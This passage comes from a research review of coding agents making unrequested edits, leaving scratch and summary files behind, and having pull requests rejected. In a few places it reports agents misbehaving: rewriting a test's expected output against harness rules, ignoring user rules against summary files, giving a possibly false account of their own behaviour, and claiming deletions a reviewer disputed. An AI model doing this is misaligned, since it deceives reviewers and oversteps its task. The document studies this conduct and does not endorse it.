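In the larger set of damaged functions, wrong slice bounds, which make a program take one item too many or too few from a list, led to the largest edits, with an average excess of 0.353. Wrong list indexes (0.244) and reversed sort orders (0.239) came next. Inverted conditions had a lower excess (0.207) but led to the most added complexity (1.46).

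Models repaired slice-bound bugs more often than any other kind in the comparison (87.4%), so difficulty doesn't explain this pattern. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such bugs are ambiguous because a wrong index can make it look as if the function lacks safety checks, which the model then adds.

More reasoning had mixed effects. When Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of the same model on functions both repaired, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most models, but not for Claude Opus 4.7. Reasoning also made GPT-5.5's repairs more complex. In the full results, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 made larger and more complex edits with more reasoning.

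Larger models don't reliably make smaller edits either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), the larger models generally repaired more functions, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

Newer models often do better than older ones from the same company, with exceptions. Without extended reasoning, the score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet fell from 0.278 in version 3.5 to 0.151 in version 4 and 0.101 in version 4.6. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 0.310 for GPT-4.1 to 0.397 for GPT-5, then fell to 0.299 for GPT-5.5.

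GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest models that Zhu and colleagues tested, and several generations have followed. Goel and colleagues' repository study, which includes Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, has a different ranking, with OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models among those that add the least unneeded code. Either OpenAI's newer models add less than its older ones did, or models behave differently when editing a repository than when writing a complete function.

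### The same problem when models are told to edit minimally

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai et al., 2026) also puts bugs into working programs, but it tells every model to make minimal edits. It measures recall, the share of the bugs that the model fixed, and precision, the share of the model's edited lines that were needed for the repair. If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both by editing ten lines, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%.

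A program can contain several bugs, so Chai and colleagues check them one at a time. They take the model's edit for one bug, apply the known fixes for all the others, and run the tests. They don't deduct points when a fix is up to two lines longer than the known one, provided the extra lines are needed.

On 5,751 programs with one-line bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76.1% of the time with 39.7% precision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often (75.7%) with 71.8% precision. These scores understate how well the models do on ordinary bugs, because Chai and colleagues had removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly.

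They tested newer models on 484 programs with longer bugs, some in files from real repositories. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a precision of 77.8%, and GPT-5.5 had 60.9%, although GPT-5.5 passed more tests than Opus. Zhu and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 made larger edits than the other two, so the difference appears under more than one measure.

On a sample of 500 programs, models that could retry, or could see the tests and error messages, fixed more bugs but were usually no more precise. Even Claude Code reached only about 50% precision.

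Chai and colleagues also examined passing repairs that contained extra edits. About 67% of the edits changed correct code, 14% were correct but longer than necessary, 10% added redundant checks, 8% rewrote the whole solution, and 2% fixed real bugs that the benchmark's creators had missed. Redundant checks were far more common in the largest repairs that Zhu and colleagues labeled. The instruction to edit minimally may have discouraged such checks, but the two studies also chose and counted their cases differently.

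Both benchmarks show that models often change far more of a small function than they need to, but neither compares models with people. So their results are compatible with the finding that agents' code in whole repositories is about as lean as developers' code when judged by the task tests.

### Refactoring

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a method or splitting it in two. It is called tangled when it is part of a patch with another purpose. In one extreme case, a request to remove three lines of dead code led to a pull request with 16,881 lines of changes. Such cases suggest that agents refactor more than people do.

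In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared patches by developers and agents for 128 issues from Java projects. They read every issue to make sure none was mainly a request for refactoring. They then ran RefactoringMiner, a program that recognizes more than 100 types of refactoring, on the developers' patches and 3,691 agent patches. The agents combined three harnesses with 12 models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

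| | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with tangled refactoring | 21.43% | 36.72% |
| Refactorings per patch | 0.66 | 1.75 |
| Different types of refactoring | 73 | 46 |

The agents therefore refactored less often and less heavily than the developers. They used more refactoring types, but this is weak evidence of more varied habits, because the agents' sample had 3,691 patches and the developers' had 128, and a larger sample will include more rare types. All 73 types appeared in patches from one harness, SWE-agent, while the other two harnesses each had about 35, fewer than the developers.

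Agents most often gave a name to part of a long expression, which RefactoringMiner calls Extract Variable, while developers most often moved a piece of code into its own method. The frequency of refactoring also depended on the harness, with 25.85% of SWE-agent's patches containing refactoring, compared with 14.68% of those from OpenHands, another open-source harness.

When an agent and a developer worked on the same fix, only the agent refactored in 10.65% of cases, and only the developer did in 25.52%. The agent-only refactorings are the most likely to be unrequested, although some fixes do need a structural change.

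So these models did not refactor more than people on these tasks, though newer models may behave differently. Reviewers may be objecting to refactoring in places where the developer would have left the code alone. Tian and colleagues had two AI models judge the agents' refactorings as part of a clean-up tool called RefUntangle. One labelled 46% of them unnecessary and the other 58%. But nobody checked these labels against human judgments on a large scale, and the two models didn't judge the developers' refactorings.

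#### Refactoring and broken builds

A Java program must be compiled, or translated into a form that can run, before anyone can test it. Tian and colleagues compared agents' patches with and without refactoring, adjusting for the model, harness, task difficulty, patch size and other factors. Patches with refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling. If half of the patches without refactoring compiled, about 30% of otherwise similar patches with refactoring would.

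In one task for Jackson, a Java library for handling JSON data, agents had to add a new way of calling a method. Twenty-two patches did this correctly by leaving the old method in place and adding a second version with one more input. An agent running Qwen2.5-72B changed the old method instead, and the code no longer compiled because another part of the library required the original version.

The odds of solving the issue were 9% higher with refactoring, but the difference was not statistically significant. But refactorings that changed methods were associated with much lower odds of both compiling and solving the issue, while those that removed something, such as an unused input, were associated with higher odds of both. These results don't prove that refactoring causes failures, since an agent that has misunderstood the code may be more likely to restructure it.

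### Reformatting

There is little evidence on unrequested reformatting. Zhu and colleagues remove formatting before measuring, and RefactoringMiner detects changes in structure rather than formatting. The best available figure comes from Goel and colleagues, who found that changes to comments, built-in documentation and formatting together made up 5% of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified, or roughly one such block for every seven patches.

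This may understate the problem. Goel and colleagues count a block as formatting only if it changes nothing else, so a fix with reformatted lines around it counts entirely as code. They also count blocks rather than lines, so reindenting a long passage can count as a single edit. Their agents worked on well-maintained Python projects, and other projects may give an agent more to tidy up.

*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) describes typical formatting edits by agents: shortening long lines, removing trailing spaces, correcting indentation, and moving imports to the top of a file. Moving an import, which loads code from elsewhere, can change how a program runs. For example, a developer may have placed it further down to stop two files from trying to load each other. These pull requests were meant to clean up code, so they can't be used to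 measure how often agents make such edits unasked.

### New dependencies

A dependency is a package of outside code that a project relies on. Adding one takes a single line in a configuration file, but the maintainers then have to keep the package up to date, and the project is exposed to the package's security flaws. Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

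*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 345 of 26,760 agent-authored pull requests, or 1.3%, added a dependency. The share was 6.1% in C# projects, 2.8% in Python, and at most 0.2% in TypeScript and Go. Many of the most common additions were testing and development tools, such as pytest.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset and found 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests by agents. About 24,000 of these changes (45%) were additions, compared with the 2,128 that Twist and Zhang counted. Singla and colleagues covered more programming languages, and a pull request that sets up a new project can add dozens of packages at once, but it isn't clear that this explains a tenfold difference, so the true rate is uncertain.

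Singla and colleagues also looked at 6,618 pull requests by people, which averaged about 9.6 dependency changes each, compared with 1.6 for agents. This doesn't prove that agents are more restrained, because people and agents may have been doing different kinds of work, but it doesn't support the idea that agents add more packages than people do.

Of the dependency versions that agents added or updated to, 2.46% had a security flaw that was already public, compared with 1.64% for people. A safe version was available in about 87% of the cases where agents chose a flawed version.

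These figures don't show how many of the new packages were unnecessary. Singla and colleagues note that the dataset doesn't record whether the project already had code that could do the same job. They have proposed a benchmark to test this. For example, an agent might have to fix a date-reading function in a project that already includes a suitable package, and it would fail if it added another package, even if its code worked.

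## Leftover files: reproduction scripts, tests and summary documents

Besides changing existing code, an agent may write a script to trigger a bug, a test to check its fix, or a document describing what it did. These files can help during the run, but if the agent doesn't delete them, a reviewer has to work out whether they belong in the project.

### Why agents write these files

An agent can't see the task tests, so it usually checks its fix by running a reproduction script before and after changing the code.

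Some harnesses require agents to write a reproduction script. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example workflow, or fixed plan, for an agent that reproduces a GitHub issue and fixes it with "a minimal git patch". The plan has five goals: explore the repository, reproduce the issue with a script, change the source code, rerun the script and the regression tests, and submit the patch. Deleting the script is not among these goals, so an agent could meet all five and still submit the script with the patch.

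Other harnesses include a cleanup step. *DUPLEX* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works in three stages. In the first, it writes a reproduction script and a report restating the issue in technical terms. It saves both for the second stage, which starts without the earlier conversation, and edits the code there until the script passes. In the third, it removes temporary scripts, unused code and other leftovers. The agent solved 327 of 500 tasks with this division into stages and 317 without it. This small difference doesn't show how much the script itself helped.

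In its prompting guide for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic writes that these models sometimes use new files, especially Python scripts, as a "temporary scratchpad", and that this can improve results on coding tasks. The guide includes a sample instruction for users who want the model to delete such files at the end.

Files can also serve as memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long task may need several sessions. For these tasks, Anthropic recommends keeping progress notes in a text file and test results in a structured file, so that the next session can continue the work.

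Prompts that explicitly forbid submitting the script are harder to find. Goel and colleagues wrote one that forbids leaving reproduction scripts and debugging prints in the final working copy, but they never ran the experiment it was meant for. Another option is to remove the files after the run, as METR did with debugging files before maintainers reviewed its agents' patches.

### Tests and scripts in patches from 2025

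Luo and colleagues checked by hand which passing patches from their 28 leaderboard systems contained edits to tests or reproduction scripts. The number per system ranged from 0 to 320, with a median of 7. Their counts add up to 1,397 of 7,783 patches, or 18%, and five systems produced more than three-quarters of those 1,397.

The table shows those five systems and some others. The last column gives the average size of each system's patches relative to the developers' patches.

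| System | Model | Patches with test or script edits | Share | Average relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | SWE-agent-LM-32B | 201 of 201 | 100% | 46 times |
| Zai | GLM 4.6 | 320 of 341 | 94% | 152 times |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 136 of 168 | 81% | 11 times |
| EntroPO | QwenCoder 30B | 239 of 302 | 79% | 46 times |
| Refact | Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 of 372 | 54% | 7.5 times |
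| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 33 of 116 | 28% | 5.7 times |
| DeepSWE (the 2025 model) | DeepSWE | 57 of 294 | 19% | 1.7 times |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43 of 333 | 13% | 7.9 times |
| Augment | Claude Sonnet 4 | 38 of 352 | 11% | 2.9 times |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 of 312 | 3% | 3.8 times |
| Moatless | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 354 | 1% | 2.3 times |
| Lingxi | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 373 | 0% | 1.8 times |

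The four systems whose patches were more than ten times as large as the developers' have the highest shares but not the four highest counts, since Refact had 200 such patches and SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 136.

Both the model and the harness seem to matter. The share ranged from 3% to 100% across models run in SWE-agent, and from zero in Lingxi to 54% in Refact when the model was Claude Sonnet 4. It was also zero for Trae, Agentless, AutoCodeRover and SWE-Fixer. Agentless takes a model through fixed steps instead of letting it work freely in the repository, so the model has less opportunity to leave files behind.

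These counts are an upper limit on leftover files, because they don't distinguish forgotten scripts from regression tests that the project might want to keep. The DeepSWE model edited tests or scripts in about a fifth of its patches, but those edits were probably small, because its patches were on average only 1.7 times the size of the developers' patches.

Failed runs may leave more files behind. Deng and colleagues examined the 223 tasks that Qwen3-Coder-480B failed to solve in mini-swe-agent, a simpler relative of SWE-agent. The agent submitted a patch for 202 of them, and 162 of these patches (80%) contained temporary scripts, generated files or other material that didn't belong. One patch for Sphinx, a program that builds documentation, included the built documentation. The patch had 1,136 changes, 367 of them to binary files, and was more than 15 million characters long.

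Successful patches from the same model and harness had a median size of 6,723 bytes but a mean of 78,026, so they must also have included a few huge ones. For AutoCodeRover with the same model, the median was 934 bytes and the mean 1,283. The two systems solved different tasks, but that can hardly explain a sixtyfold difference in the mean.

### Tracing unneeded code to the step that wrote it

In their study of 18 newer models, Goel and colleagues tested whether forgotten debugging work was the main source of surplus code. If it were, a harness could solve much of the problem by deleting that work. They replayed each run's edits in order, recorded which step last wrote or deleted each line, and then labeled the steps by purpose.

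A step counted as reproducing the bug if the agent created a file in that step and ran it within the next three. An edit that added only print or logging lines counted as probing for the cause. GPT-6.1 Sol then labeled the remaining steps, using the issue, the earlier steps and the agent's own comments on its work.

On SWE-bench Verified, only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks (3.9%) came from debugging steps, and those 154 were spread over just 55 patches. Steps that wrote the fix produced 83%:

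| Purpose of the step | Unneeded code blocks | Share of all unneeded code blocks | Share of the step's own code blocks that were unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | 3,315 | 83% | 25% |
| Revising the fix | 438 | 11% | 29% |
| Probing for the cause | 120 | 3% | 40% |
| Undoing earlier changes | 79 | 2% | 53% |
| Reproducing the bug | 33 | 1% | 30% |

Code from a debugging step is more likely to be unneeded than code from the fix, but very little of it remains in the final code. On the longer tasks of the DeepSWE benchmark, just under 4% of the unneeded code again came from debugging steps. Most unneeded code is therefore part of what the agent presents as its solution, and deleting scratch work wouldn't remove it.

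Before the main experiments, the researchers registered the hypothesis that debugging steps would account for at least 40% of all unneeded edits. Across all kinds of files, the share was 25.7%. But 4,676 of the 4,898 blocks from debugging steps were in test files, and the researchers describe these as regression tests that the agent wrote before the fix. The 3.9% figure covers only code, a restriction they added after a pilot study showed that most extra edits were tests.

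The labels are also uncertain. Nobody checked them by hand, although in a sample, a second AI model agreed with 89% of the labels on whether a step was debugging. If an agent wrote a line while debugging and changed it while writing the fix, the line counts as part of the fix. Counting all revisions of the fix as debugging would raise debugging's share of unneeded code to only 14.8%.

### How both results can be right

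Luo and colleagues found that some systems left tests or scripts in nearly every patch, while Goel and colleagues found hardly any debugging code. Much of this difference comes from what they counted. In Goel and colleagues' newer study, 81.5% of patches edit a test file, so most of the patches would probably have counted as having test or script edits in Luo and colleagues' study. Newer models still make these edits, but the edits no longer make the typical patch dozens of times larger than the developer's.

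Goel and colleagues classify any file whose name begins with "test_" and ends in ".py" as a test, whatever folder it is in. A forgotten script in the top folder therefore counts as a test if it is called test_fix.py, but as code if it is called reproduce.py. A summary of the agent's work counts as documentation if it is a text file or a Markdown file (a simple format for text documents).

The data do put an upper limit on the number of scratch scripts that look like tests. Of the 11,640 test blocks on SWE-bench Verified, 9,617 were in files that the benchmark's grader resets, which are the test files the project's developers changed for the same issue. A scratch script would almost always be among the other 2,023. Each new file counts as one block, so there were at most three such scripts for every ten patches. The real number is probably much lower, because the 2,023 also include proper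 tests in other files.

Better models may also explain part of the difference. In SWE-agent, the share of patches with test or script edits fell from 81% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but rose to 13% with Claude Sonnet 4, so the share doesn't always fall with newer models. The harness may be another reason. Goel and colleagues traced steps only in Copilot CLI, and the large differences among systems running Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that results could differ in another harness.

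Both studies cover only patches that passed their tests. The untidy patches that Deng and colleagues describe came from failed runs, where an agent may run out of steps before it can clean up. Goel and colleagues also dropped 239 successful patches, or 3.3%, mostly because replaying the edits didn't reproduce the submitted files. Patches with program-generated files may be overrepresented among the dropped patches, since those files don't come from the agent's edits. How often current agents leave scratch files in failed or abandoned work is still unknown.

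### Tests that agents add

Added tests are the hardest of these files to judge, because they all add code to read and maintain, but only good ones protect the project later. Models differ greatly in how often they add tests. In the study by Goel and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra edited tests in all 400 of its analyzed patches, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367.

Harnesses also differ in what they allow. The instructions in mini-swe-agent forbid changing the project's tests, and Deng and colleagues found 32 failed runs that broke this rule. In one, the agent rewrote the expected output in a Django test to match the new code. Such an edit can be right when the task is meant to change the output, but it can also hide a new bug, so a reviewer has to check.

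Most of the added material looks like real tests. In the study by Goel and colleagues, about 75% of the test blocks define or change a test function, 15% edit helper code or test data, and 10% only import other code.

The researchers used mutation testing to find out whether the tests were any good. They put small artificial bugs, called mutants, into the agents' code and checked which tests failed. In the parse_date example, a mutant might return 0 instead of None for empty text. A test that checks for None would catch it, but a test that only checks that the function raises no error would not.

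The researchers tried 1,962 mutants across 271 tasks. These are the shares that each set of tests caught:

| Tests | Mutants caught |
|---|---|
| Existing regression tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% |
| Tests the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's task tests | 77.1% |

Agents' tests also caught 102 (22.7%) of the mutants that the task tests missed, which is good evidence against treating added tests as clutter.

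The comparison with the existing tests somewhat favors the agents. The mutants are variations on code the agent had just written and tested, whereas the existing tests were written before the fix. The results also cover only tasks on which the agent succeeded. When an agent has misunderstood the task, its tests may confirm the misunderstanding.

Other signs also suggest that not every added test is worth keeping. In 52% of the patches with tests, the agent wrote every test after finishing the code the task needed. Only 8.7% of the patches with tests came from runs in which a test failed before the fix and passed afterwards, which is the clearest evidence that a test detects the original bug. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 38.2%, so the low average isn't a fixed limit for agents.

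Some tests also exist only because of other surplus code. Among patches that contained both tests and unneeded source code, 37.8% of the test blocks referred to names found only in the unneeded code. If a reviewer asks the agent to remove an unrequested feature, the tests that refer to it must also be removed or changed.

### Summary documents

In the second half of 2025, many Cursor users complained that Claude models kept creating files nobody had asked for, especially documents describing the agent's own work. These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post, so they show that the behavior existed but not how common it was.

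An early complaint came from a user called the1dv in *Why is Claude 4 on Cursor suddenly creating new files for EVERYTHING*. When asked to update documentation, the agent wrote a Python program to do it. The user was running a version of Cursor built on August 29, 2025. Anthropic's prompting guide describes similar behavior in Claude 4 models, which may write helper scripts for complex refactoring instead of using the standard tools directly.

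By October the complaints were mostly about Markdown files. In the thread *Claude 4.5 sonnet keeps writing long .md files*, where one poster cited a Cursor version from October 10, a user reported four to six of these files for every task. Another told the model not to write summaries in Markdown, and it wrote them as plain text files. In a bug report titled *Claude Haiku 4.5 auto create .md file for small enhance*, filed against a version built on October 14, a user reported getting several documents for a two-line change.

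On November 27, Rubanskyi (2025) reported the same problem outside Cursor, in Atlassian's coding agent Rovo Dev (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 is creating a lot of unnecessary .md files*). For changes of about 20 lines, the agent sometimes wrote two or three documents of more than 60 lines each, which largely repeated what it had already told the user on screen.

Another Cursor thread, *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown “Work Summary” Files?*, has no visible date but mentions Claude Opus 4.5, so it is from late November 2025 or later. After one change to a notification system, the agent wrote five documents: an overview, a full description, flowcharts, a template reference and a deployment guide. In an undated thread, *Claude models WITH CURSOR constantly (& wastefully) generate .md docs files*, a user describes deleting hundreds of documents that the agent kept updating with every task.

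#### Explanations for the summaries

Some users blamed the model because they had seen the same behavior in Claude Code. One user had never had the problem with earlier versions of Sonnet or with Opus. People who appear to be Cursor staff also called it a "known issue" with Claude models, and one added in *Getting insane amount of .md files* that Sonnet 4.5 can ignore rules against it.

Others suspected the system prompt, the standing instructions that a harness sends with the user's request. In the thread *Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps creating useless .md, .sh, .txt or test files*, a user asked the model why it kept writing reports, and it answered that the user had told it to. This is weak evidence, since a model's account of its own behavior can be wrong. Rubanskyi also suspected Rovo Dev's system prompt. The model that the two companies share is a simpler explanation than the same mistake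 in both system prompts.

The problem may also depend on the situation. In its first reply to the1dv, Cursor pointed to long chats and conflicting instructions, and another user noticed the problem after the model had repeatedly failed to use a tool. Someone else suggested that the model was imitating Markdown files already in the project. That would fit what happened to the user with hundreds of documents, who had the problem in every project but most often in one.

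Anthropic's advice on long tasks suggests another possibility. A model that has learned to keep notes for its next session might also write them after a two-line change, when there is no next session. Nobody seems to have tested this.

According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Claude Code's system prompt used to forbid creating planning, decision and analysis documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic has since removed more than 80% of the prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and now relies on their judgment for decisions like this.

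Anthropic reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after the cut. That doesn't show whether the newer models have stopped leaving extra files, because evaluations that only run tests don't detect an unneeded summary file.

There doesn't seem to be a published count of summary documents in agents' pull requests. The closest figure comes from Goel and colleagues, who classify 13% of extra edits on SWE-bench Verified as documentation. That is about 2,500 blocks, or a little more than one for every three patches. But the category also includes corrections to existing manuals and changelogs, where many projects expect an entry for each fix. A new 200-line summary and a single changelog line each count as one block.

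## What reviewers report and which patches they reject

Tian and colleagues report that an agent's pull request to the project balatro-rs changed 16,881 lines across 89 files to remove three lines of dead code. Developers compared the effect to a buffer overflow, a serious security flaw. Tian and colleagues also report a milder case from celestia-core, where an agent only had to raise the timeout in a test that sometimes failed at random, but made many other edits as well. The reviewer told it that test code doesn't need defensive coding and wrote, "Please limit the changes to absolute minimum." The developers wanted the extra code removed before the patch could proceed.

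These examples are hand-picked, and the same researchers found that agents mix refactoring into their patches less often than developers do. But the timeout case shows that counting rejections misses some unwanted edits. If a reviewer makes an agent trim its patch and then merges it, the pull request counts as a success, even though the reviewer spent time on an unwanted change.

### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass the tests

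METR asked four maintainers whether they would merge agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 47 patches by human developers, without knowing which ones humans had written.

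Because the maintainers accepted about 68% of the human patches, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. A patch that fails the tests counts as rejected. On this scale, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

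The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so some of this variation may come from how strict each person was.

Maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they probably rejected many human patches over details. Details don't explain the gap for agents, though, because the gap was about the same when METR used a looser standard that passed any patch a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way there.

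#### Where surplus edits fit among the reasons

METR's three reasons for rejecting a patch don't include unrequested edits. Such edits could be counted under "code quality" or, if they did damage, under "breaks other code". But a patch without any can also fail on quality, for example by ignoring the project's standards.

The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches from it that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often, but many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on it than the Anthropic models.

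The study provides little evidence about tidiness. METR deleted leftover debugging files before the review, because nobody had told the agents to remove them, and it asked maintainers to ignore their usual requirements for tests. An agent's results therefore did not depend on whether it left a reproduction script behind or wrote good tests.

Unlike in a normal review, the maintainers also couldn't run the project's automated checks, and the agents couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors usually can. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

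### Choosing between two working repairs

Zhu and colleagues tested whether people prefer smaller edits. Three annotators, each with five to ten years of development experience, compared 100 pairs of repairs. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same damaged function and passed its tests, and the annotators didn't know where the repairs came from. For each pair, they chose which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code.

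When a majority of annotators preferred one repair, they chose the one with the lower excess edit distance as easier to review 94.8% of the time and as more faithful 96.9% of the time. Added cognitive complexity, which measures extra branches and nesting, predicted their preferences less well. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), it scored 0.46 for ease of review, compared with 0.90 for excess edit distance. The annotators therefore seem to have cared more about how much had changed than about how complicated the new code was.

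This is good evidence that surplus edits make a repair harder to review. It is weaker evidence that they lead to rejection, because a maintainer usually has just one patch to judge and may accept a bulky one that works. The functions were also about ten lines long, and their bugs needed only tiny fixes. In a real project, a larger patch may include tests or handle cases that the smaller one misses.

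### Reasons for closing real pull requests

Several research teams have read rejected pull requests to find out why they failed. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same people had made in the same projects without it. The projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others.

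The researchers read all 92 rejected agent-made pull requests. The most common stated reasons for rejection were that the team had chosen another solution (11 cases) and that the pull request existed only to trigger automated checks (five). "Too large" tied for third, with three cases. Someone closed one of those three "in favor of smaller, more focused PRs".

Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, applied largely the same categories to the AIDev dataset. They read 109 rejected pull requests from each of the dataset's five agents and 109 from people. Eight of the 545 agent pull requests were rejected for being too large, seven of them from Claude Code. No human pull request was rejected for size, but only 41 of the human rejections came with an explanation. At the agents' rate, about two of those 41 would have been for size, so finding none is weak evidence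 that people's pull requests are rejected for size less often.

Two other teams used AIDev but defined their own categories. For *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests, 562 of which were still available. For *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) read 306 rejected bug fixes by four of the agents, excluding OpenAI Codex.

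The table groups the four teams' categories. Some of the counts come from converting percentages.

| Study | Rejected agent pull requests | No reason found | Too large, excessive or too complex | Wrong, incomplete or failing checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 59 | 4 | 1 |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 376 | 9 | 6 |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 228 | up to 24 | 133 |
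| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 151 | no such category | 43 |

Among rejections with a known reason, excess accounts for about 12% in the first study, 5% in the second and at most 7% in the third. The third figure is an upper limit because Ehsani and colleagues' category, "unwanted feature", also covers changes that don't fit the project's goals. Their examples include a reviewer's comment, "This is a LOT to review", but also a pull request that newer work had superseded.

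The studies' findings differ much more on faulty code. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, 40% of the explained rejections were for code that was wrong, incomplete or failed the project's automated checks. Failed checks made up 99 of those 133 cases. The first two studies have no category for failed checks, which probably explains much of the difference.

Many of the remaining rejections had little to do with the code. Ehsani and colleagues found 142 pull requests that duplicated others. In the bug-fix study, the most common reason was inactivity (53 cases), and in another 23 cases the agent had failed, for example by becoming unreachable.

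The last three studies use the same dataset, so they may include some of the same pull requests and aren't fully independent. Their data end in mid-2025, and reviewers may reject pull requests from newer agents for different reasons.

#### Excess filed under another reason

These studies give each pull request one main reason, which can hide surplus edits. Watanabe and colleagues describe one pull request where the reviewer complained that the code was badly extracted, contained made-up material and new changes to the CSS (web page styling), and broke the user interface. They treat this as a functional failure, although the reviewer also objected to the extra changes.

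Surplus edits can also cause patches to fail automated checks. In Java projects, agents' patches that included refactoring were less likely to compile. If a surplus edit breaks the build, these studies will record a failed check. Automated checks often cover formatting too, so a patch can fail them even if the program works.

#### Pull requests closed without a word

The larger problem is that 41% to 69% of rejections in the four studies have no stated reason. A maintainer who receives a pull request with thousands of changed lines may well close it without comment. If that happens often, the studies undercount rejections for size.

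Many pull requests closed without explanation may not have been rejected because of their code. Nakashima and colleagues noticed that contributors sometimes open a pull request and close it themselves the same day, without any discussion. Others opened pull requests just to try out an agent. Devin can automatically close pull requests after a period of inactivity, which accounted for 32% of its rejections in their sample. We therefore can't assume that unexplained closures have the same causes as explained ones, or that most of them are due to size.

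### What changes before a merge

Since reviewers can ask for changes instead of rejecting a patch, surplus edits may show up in revisions. Of the 475 agent-made pull requests that projects merged in the study by Watanabe and colleagues, 214 (45.1%) changed after submission. The researchers labeled these revisions by hand, with more than one label allowed:

| Type of revision | Share of revised pull requests |
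|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 29.0% |
| Refactoring | 27.1% |
| Code style | 23.4% |
| Project housekeeping | 21.0% |
| Tests | 16.4% |
| New features | 15.4% |

The examples suggest that much of the work counted as refactoring and style involved fitting agents' code to the project rather than removing unwanted changes. In one refactoring, a reviewer moved repeated setup code into a shared module. In a style revision, someone removed unused imports, which are surplus code, and fixed the order of the others. Reviewers also added things, such as missing tests and support for multi-line comments.

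Human and agent-made pull requests needed about the same amount of revision. Projects merged 58.5% of the human ones and 54.9% of the agent-made ones without changes, a difference that was not statistically significant. When there were revisions, both groups had a median of two further commits (saved sets of changes).

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarizes work by Haider and Zimmermann, who sorted comments on agents' pull requests into twelve themes. The most common theme was whether the code worked, followed by refactoring, documentation and style. Comments about structure are also normal for human-written code. Farrag cites research from before coding agents in which most of the defects reviewers found affected how easy the code was to understand and change, not what it did.

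Farrag's study found that reviewers named existing code outside the change in 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, which is probably an underestimate. Some of these comments point to a function the agent could have reused. Writing a new version of an existing function adds surplus code, but it differs from adding an unrequested feature because the request may have needed the function's behavior.

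#### When developers send the agent back

Developers often use the agent for revisions too. Watanabe and colleagues found Claude listed as a co-author of revisions in 41.1% of the revised pull requests they examined. This usually seems to work, but Ehsani and colleagues attribute nine rejections to agents that repeatedly failed to follow a reviewer's instructions. In one of these, an angry reviewer objected to Devin's claim that it had deleted 200 lines.

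Farrag reports that Khelifi and colleagues found that people stepped in on a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human ones. When they did, they mostly gave guidance, such as explaining the project's conventions. A developer may already have corrected the agent before opening the pull request, so the smaller share doesn't mean that agents need less correction. Someone working with an agent in an editor can undo a change or tell the agent to stop, and neither will appear in the final diff.

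### Size and the chance of a merge

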